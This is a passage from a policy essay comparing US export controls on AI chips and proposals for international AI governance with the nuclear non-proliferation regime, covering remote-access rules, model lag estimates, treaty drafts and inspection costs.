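Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they could use American chips without importing them. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that American law restricted selling a chip to China but did not clearly restrict renting out the same chip over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. McQue (2026) reports suspicions in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company,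 sold Chinese firms this kind of remote access.

BIS addressed rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or owned by a parent based there. They now need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

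990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is a small cluster by today's standards. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading work over several sites. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*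 made one for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests, eight of them private so that developers could not train their models on the questions.

| Source | Comparison | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
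| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese), cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

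Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia makes, yet its model is almost three months further behind than the one from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. A gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore poor evidence that chip controls work. The gap depends at least as much on money, skill and which models companies choose to give away as on the controls.

The trend doesn't settle the matter either. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64, so Chinese developers seem to have narrowed the gap under the controls. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1. Even if Raschka is right about the trend, Chinese developers might have caught up completely if their access to chips hadn't been restricted.

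### What the controls did to China's computing power

The hardware evidence is much stronger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and the other destinations covered by the rules had provided 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. If China would otherwise have kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, the controls roughly halved its share. This estimate probably overstates their effect, because Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2023 and the American spending boom would have reduced China's share anyway.

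The 10% also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site relaying a South China Morning Post story, reports that this rented power equals about a million H100s this year. It also reports a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, published three weeks before the new rule.

China's own chips are a long way from filling the gap. In September Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 25-fold gap is equal to:

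ln 25 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 3.5 years of growth

Huawei is building one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Both studies attribute much of Huawei's weakness to export controls, and they are probably right, because Chinese factories can't buy the best chipmaking machines. Restrictions from before 2022 also contributed. The Netherlands had kept its most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and an earlier American rule made TSMC stop manufacturing for Huawei in 2020. But *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of its electricity supply could narrow the gap. Plentiful electricity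 makes inefficient chips more tolerable, though it can't replace chips that Chinese factories are unable to make.

China trails by several years in chip output but so far by only months in AI models. Chinese developers made up much of the difference by renting chips abroad, using more efficient designs, and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Smugglers also bring some Nvidia chips into China, which further weakens the controls.

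### Moonshot's expected delay

Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between its major models from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One can work out roughly what that would do to the gap. A model falls one more day behind each day until its maker replaces it, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind at its release on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December. Its average lag is therefore the lag at release plus half the time until the next model:

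Six months between models: 64 + 91 = 155 days

Twelve months between models: 64 + 182 = 246 days

The cutoff would add about three months, raising the average lag to eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months. The eight-month estimate rests on the optimistic assumption that each new Moonshot model would still come out only 64 days behind after a cutoff, and the pessimistic one that no other Chinese company would fill the gap. It also relies on a company's private forecast about a rule that is barely two weeks old, and the American government may grant some licences.

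Even if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the chip rule contributed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder at about the same time. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on the American companies' safeguards and says the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two pressures together.

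A comparison like the one between India's reactors on imported and domestic uranium might separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the safeguards against distillation. All Chinese developers face the same safeguards, but some depend more than others on rented American chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If developers that use Huawei chips keep to their schedules while those that rent abroad fall behind, the chip rule is the more likely cause of the delays.

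### The cost to everyone else

Nvidia has lost a lot of business in China. In April 2025 the American government began requiring licences to export the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. It still had record revenue of about $47 billion in that quarter, because other customers wanted more chips than it could supply.

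Some sales are now lost because China chooses not to buy. Hart reports that the controls have made Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, though this is a brief claim on a minor news site. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases. If Hart is right, this resembles Devanney's point that threatening to cut off nuclear fuel gives countries a reason to make their own.

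Other customers may use the computing power that Chinese companies can't rent. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300, a newer Nvidia chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If the rule caused that drop, other customers gained a little from China's loss, much as another buyer can take a reactor builder's free slot. But the figures cover only about a month, and the drop could have had other causes.

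Third countries have a better claim to have been harmed. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that Chinese users will get them. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so a Brazilian bank that wants its own AI data centre needs permission that a qualifying American cloud company building one in Brazil does not. This unequal treatment resembles what West Germany and Japan complained about in the 1960s over nuclear inspections. Nobody yet knows how many licence applications BIS will delay or refuse.

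The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warned that bills to restrict remote access and the export of AI systems would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in China.

The harm to ordinary Chinese users is the hardest to measure, and no good estimate seems to exist. They can use models that are only months behind the best, so they have probably lost few kinds of service altogether. But their service may be slower or more limited because companies are short of chips. Hospitals and translation companies face the same shortage, even though their work is harmless.

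### Compared with nuclear denial

Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate for chips than for nuclear fuel. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel that is too dilute for a bomb, but there is no equivalent grade of chip. The same H100 can train a model to read X-rays or to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. The H20 was an attempt at a weaker, safer chip, but enough weak chips can do the work of strong ones, as CSIS noted of the first rules. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but they would learn little about what chips are computing by counting them.

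The rule-makers have tried to distinguish some commercial uses. BIS (2026) says it supports the worldwide use of American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes", and the November rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos to show. But Morrison Foerster describes the long-term aim as limiting the computing power China needs for advanced AI with "military and civilian purposes". Nuclear suppliers could honestly tell most customers that they were free to generate electricity, but the United States can't give China a similar assurance about AI.

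Substitutes have appeared faster for AI than they did for nuclear fuel and parts, though the speed depends on what needs replacing. India took decades to build an industry that could do without foreign suppliers. Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor by September 2023, eleven months after the first rules, but China will need many years to replace Nvidia's total output. Developers can replace some of the missing hardware with better software in months. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and says it performs as well as models three or four times larger. Renting chips in other countries had no nuclear equivalent, since India could not have run its factories on electricity from a reactor in Canada.

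The chip controls offer China almost nothing in return for cooperating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members nuclear trade, and India regained that trade in 2008 by accepting more inspection. Accepting inspection of its data centres would not entitle China to any chips, and Washington can withdraw permission to buy the H200 at any time. The rewards have gone to other supplier countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, for joining the controls. The Diffusion Rule came closer to the nuclear bargain, because middle-tier countries could have got more chips by accepting security terms, but it excluded China and never took effect. Several proposals for AI treaties would offer countries something in return for accepting limits. Without such an offer, China has little reason to cooperate rather than look for substitutes.

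Delaying access to AI chips also loses its value much sooner than delaying uranium enrichment. Bomb designs from the 1940s would still work, so keeping a country from enriching uranium for thirty years protects its neighbours throughout that time. New AI computing capacity, however, grows about 2.5-fold a year, or about sixfold in two years. If the United States blocked a shipment of chips equal to a tenth of the world's new capacity, the same shipment would be less than 2% of new capacity two years later. BIS therefore has to keep revising its limits, whereas the 20% line between low and high enrichment has lasted since the 1950s.

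The value of a few months' lead depends on what the controls are supposed to prevent. If the aim is to keep China from gaining a particular capability at all, the benefit soon ends. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. American models could presumably have done this about half a year earlier, so defenders had only that long to prepare. If the aim is to keep China from overtaking the United States, a steady lead of a few months stays useful for as long as it lasts, but the United States has to keep renewing it.

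## 2023 to 2026: the nuclear precedent in proposals for governing AI

Since 2023, companies and researchers have proposed arrangements for governing AI that are broader than the American chip controls and copy parts of the nuclear system. A few copy its promise of peaceful benefits as well as its restrictions.

### Proposals modelled on the nuclear system

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict how companies used them. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could adopt them before an international body existed.

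This authority would be more powerful than the IAEA, which checks where nuclear material goes but can't forbid a country from running a reactor. It would also cover less, because OpenAI wanted to exempt models below the threshold from licences and audits, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to account for nearly all their nuclear material. The exemption would protect most civilian AI as long as the threshold stayed above what ordinary companies do. But it isn't equivalent to Article IV, because it wouldn't give anyone a right to powerful AI or a promise of help in building it.

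*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) is closer to the bargain of 1968. It proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group whose members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. The group could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and models. The agreement would not cover models that tests showed to be harmless.

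On sharing, O'Keefe goes further than Article IV. In the 1960s exporters refused to accept a duty to contribute to other countries' nuclear programmes, but he would oblige the countries that gain most from AI to contribute. The recipients could choose cheap access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training or cash. He wants them to take the lead in drafting these terms, partly because some developing countries think the IAEA's assistance fell short. He admits that nobody knows what a fair scheme would look like, and he worries that a country might take chips and models and then leave. (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also raises the question of how to reward countries for taking part.)

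Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put deterrence first. They expect rival powers to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance. The non-proliferation part of their plan concerns terrorists and "small pariah states", and aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also report their location and stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed their permission to run. Chip suppliers would then have a lasting hold over customers, as reactor suppliers do through fuel.

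The proposal offers civilian users practical rather than legal protection. Buyers with good records could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. The proposal leaves benefit-sharing to later negotiations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly binds governments, which joined partly because it promised them nuclear trade, but the proposal describes it as having united powers to keep bomb material from terrorists.

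### Treaties that would cap or pause training

Some researchers want to halt the most advanced AI development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, and the halt could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods.

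| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The last column shows why they would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The ban would affect a lot of ordinary AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale or heavily retrain existing ones.

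The draft's preamble follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promises to preserve access to AI's benefits. A technical body could permit larger training runs for self-driving cars, medicine and other safe uses, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption. Members would therefore need permission for these runs, whereas Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms a right they already have to peaceful nuclear energy.

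In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building the pause into the hardware. Chips could not exceed a set amount of calculation or join large clusters. They also propose a worldwide chip register and production quotas. Quotas would hurt civilian users most directly, since hospitals and AI laboratories buy chips from the same factories.

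Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The two governments have since begun to discuss measures that fall far short of one. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the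 talks contains that agreement.

### The missing line between civil and military AI

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that governments could control nuclear weapons because they could tell civilian from military activity, but that AI has no such dividing line. A model that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Some proposals for governing AI exaggerate how clear the line was between peaceful and military nuclear technology. Contrary to their claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, France gets a tenth of its nuclear electricity from recycled plutonium. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel also takes three-quarters of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Governments had to draw the line themselves by agreeing on levels of enrichment and on which plants to monitor most closely.

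Their main point still holds, because governments could draw that line without restricting ordinary reactors. A limit on training is the nearest equivalent for AI, but the limits now proposed would forbid some of the most useful civilian models. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict conduct. The United States and China could limit their use of AI in influence operations, for example, and warn each other before large training runs. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before release. Rules like these would do little to hold back civilian AI, but they depend on governments keeping promises that are hard to check.

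AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) stresses that AI is useful in almost every industry. This makes a badly designed rule more harmful for AI than for nuclear energy. A country that can't get a reactor can generate the same electricity from coal or gas, but a company that can't get a capable model may have no substitute.

The essay also argues that no AI input can be withheld the way enriched uranium can, because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies will learn to make better ones, and improved software reduces the need for them. So far China's experience supports this only in part, since export controls have left its chip output years behind but its models only months behind. The essay also overstates the contrast with uranium, since the ability to enrich uranium is scarce but the ore is fairly common.

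Finally, the essay argues that one old atomic bomb transforms a country's military position, while an old AI model is merely worse than a new one. A treaty therefore achieves much more by stopping a country just short of a bomb than by keeping it slightly behind in AI. The essay allows one exception, a superintelligence that gave its owner a lasting lead, but calls the idea unproven. Supporters of a treaty worry about that case and about losing control of such a system. Much of the dispute over the nuclear precedent is therefore about whether superintelligence is coming.

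### What a poor analogy can teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies and found that most uses of the analogy don't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence. They look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in an American lead. They also cite the nuclear plans of 1946 as proof that governments can take radical ideas seriously. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. For instance, because software is hard to inspect, several researchers have concentrated on chips.

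This is a good answer to people who call the comparison worthless, but it doesn't show that any particular proposal would work. Hatz included only studies that draw on a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so her sample favours researchers who find the comparison helpful. She sorted the studies into four subjects, none of which is the cost of controls to civilian industry: the early years of a technology, international security, institutions, and domestic safety rules.

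In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series she co-wrote, Hatz argues that Eisenhower's bargain would be hard to repeat. AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" version that countries could agree to give up. Countries in a race can't easily promise to put safety first, and withholding chips could deepen the division between rival blocs. The series instead supports "if-then commitments", which let developers continue unless tests show that a model has reached an agreed level of dangerous ability.

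Such commitments would protect civilian use better than a cap on computing, because a large but harmless model would remain legal. But Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main trigger for a pause, since testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of. Anyone who thinks that missing a single dangerous model could be fatal will accept a cap, even though it will also block some harmless civilian models.

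### The claim that fear stifled nuclear power

Opponents of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, says the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and he regards this as perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He also considers impeding AI "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

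Others make the case more calmly. CNAS (2025), published in full in Just Security, points to Germany, which closed all 17 of its reactors and came to depend more on Russian fossil fuels. It warns against letting "speculative fears trigger heavy-handed regulations" of AI. The Spectator Australia cites the record of America's nuclear regulators to warn against putting a single agency or treaty in charge of all AI.

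These writers are complaining about reactor safety rules and fear of accidents, not about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections or export controls. Germany built and ran its reactors under full inspection for decades, and it decided on the final closures after the Fukushima accident. Their examples therefore can't show that an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would stifle AI, though they may be relevant to domestic safety rules.

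The story is only partly right even about safety rules. Regulation did make American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but orders had collapsed by 1975, mainly for other reasons. The economist Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, thinks solar power is the better example of technological progress. He says the world adds about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity. Comparing capacity overstates solar's contribution, because panels produce only about 15% of their maximum output over a year and reactors about 80%. A year's new panels therefore produce about a fifth as much electricity as all the world's reactors, which is still remarkable growth.

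Safety rules would probably also slow AI differently from nuclear power. When regulators changed their requirements during a reactor's construction, workers had to tear out finished pipes and concrete while interest on the loans kept growing. An AI company can often meet a new requirement by retraining part of a model or adding a filter. The German example also supports some regulation. If one accident can make a country close working reactors, the industry has good reason to want rules that prevent such accidents.

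### Inspecting data centres

IAEA inspection costs about six cents per megawatt-hour, far too little to stop a reactor. AI inspection has no comparable record, and O'Keefe says it is unknown whether governments can do it at an acceptable cost. A rough calculation suggests the cost would be bearable at large data centres but very high at small ones.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s has ten inspectors on duty every day, each costing $14,000 a day, roughly what the IAEA spends. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the site's chips would cost $3.1 billion, or about $620 million a year if they last five years. A site with 1,000 chips and one inspector would spend about $6.2 million a year on chips.

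Large site: 10 × 365 × $14,000 ≈ $51 million a year, or 8% of the cost of the chips

Small site: 1 × 365 × $14,000 ≈ $5 million a year, or 80% of the cost of the chips

These staffing levels are guesses, but inspectors would have to check what the chips are computing, which takes more work than counting them. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access at first, and hope that monitoring devices inside the chips can replace some of it within several years. They also propose moving small clusters into larger data centres, where the owners could still use them remotely.

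Companies would probably object more to losing their secrets. West Germany and Japan had the same fear in the 1960s and won limits on inspectors' access. The draft AI treaty gives inspectors much wider access. Before a medium-sized run, a company would have to report all its training code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might inspect a site and report only whether it had obeyed the rules, but call this speculative.

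Waiting for approval would also cost money. The chips at the large site lose about $1.7 million in value every day, close to what a big reactor loses in a day's shutdown. The actual loss would be smaller, because the chips could do other work in the meantime. Even so, inspection on these terms would slow AI development more than it ever slowed nuclear power, except for developers who stay below the monitored limit.

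### Freezing the methods

The ban on peaceful nuclear explosions and the American campaign against reprocessing hardly affected the world's electricity supply, because ordinary reactors needed neither explosions nor reprocessing. A ban on AI methods would do more harm, since it would cover the methods that most developers use or want to improve.

Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on training can't last unless governments also restrict research. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unwatched, can do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, an eighth of what DeepSeek-R1 took. At that rate of improvement, such a cluster could train an equally good model in a year's work after less than two years of progress:

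ln 8 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.9 years

Al Ramiah and colleagues would ask experts to revise the cap as methods improved, but a cap that kept falling would eventually apply to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research that advances the most capable AI, and let monitored runs use only methods on an approved list. Nuclear rules mostly name what is forbidden, whereas an approved list makes every new method illegal for those runs until officials add it. If the list stayed frozen for five years, and new methods would otherwise have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year, developers would need 3⁵, or about 240, times as much computing as they would have without the freeze. Civilian users would pay for part of the extra computing.

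The closest nuclear precedent for restricting AI research is the American secrecy law of 1946, which changed other countries' reactor designs more than it stopped them from building reactors. AI restrictions could also push people towards unfamiliar methods, and Scher and colleagues fear that some of these would need far fewer chips.

Such a ban would also be difficult to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might do so. Their task would be somewhat easier because researchers need computing power to test ideas, and because few people can advance the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues put their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. But AI systems already do a growing share of this research at the leading companies, and the 2026 paper predicts that they will automate much of it, after which interviewing scientists would reveal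 less.

### Conditions on supply

Conditions on reactor sales seldom kept a country from getting a reactor, largely because another supplier was often willing to sell. Chip buyers have fewer alternatives, since no other company can soon replace Nvidia's output.

The draft treaty would restrict trade much as nuclear suppliers do. Members could normally sell each other chips after giving 14 days' notice. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, and would consider whether the buyer might leave the treaty. Non-members could buy neither. Jordan could negotiate with Russia when it could not agree on American terms for reactors, but a country that rejected this treaty's terms would have no other supplier.

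A country can, however, use AI without owning advanced chips, much as South Korea runs reactors on fuel enriched abroad. This works well as long as the supplier is reliable. But a foreign company can cut off access to its model at once, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. O'Keefe's reserved computing capacity would be safer for the recipient if it were inside the recipient's borders, but then the recipient could keep it after breaking the agreement. Open-weight models protect better against a cutoff because nobody can recall them, but Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict even these if they had advanced virology or hacking capabilities.

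Supply conditions would therefore probably matter more for AI than they did for reactors. They would also give countries a stronger reason to build their own chip industries, just as fear of a fuel cutoff made some countries want enrichment plants.

### Public fear

Accidents turned fear of nuclear power into decisions to give it up, in Italy after Chernobyl and in Germany after Fukushima. AI has had no equivalent accident so far. Klyman and Piliero note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and several studies in Hatz's review find that governments lack the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima.

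A treaty could increase fear of AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues opens with the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. Signing such a text might help opponents of harmless AI, much as Ford's and Carter's warnings about plutonium helped opponents of reactors. But people might trust ordinary AI more if they believed governments had the dangerous kind under control. Nuclear history doesn't show which effect would be larger.

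A frightened public would also find AI harder to stop than nuclear power. Opponents of a reactor can fight over a single site for decades, and if they win, the country doesn't get the electricity it would have produced. They can block a data centre the same way, but people nearby can still use models that run elsewhere, much as Italians imported French nuclear electricity after closing their own plants. Fear in one country would mostly move data centres abroad, so it would slow AI as a whole only if it spread to most of the countries that could host them.
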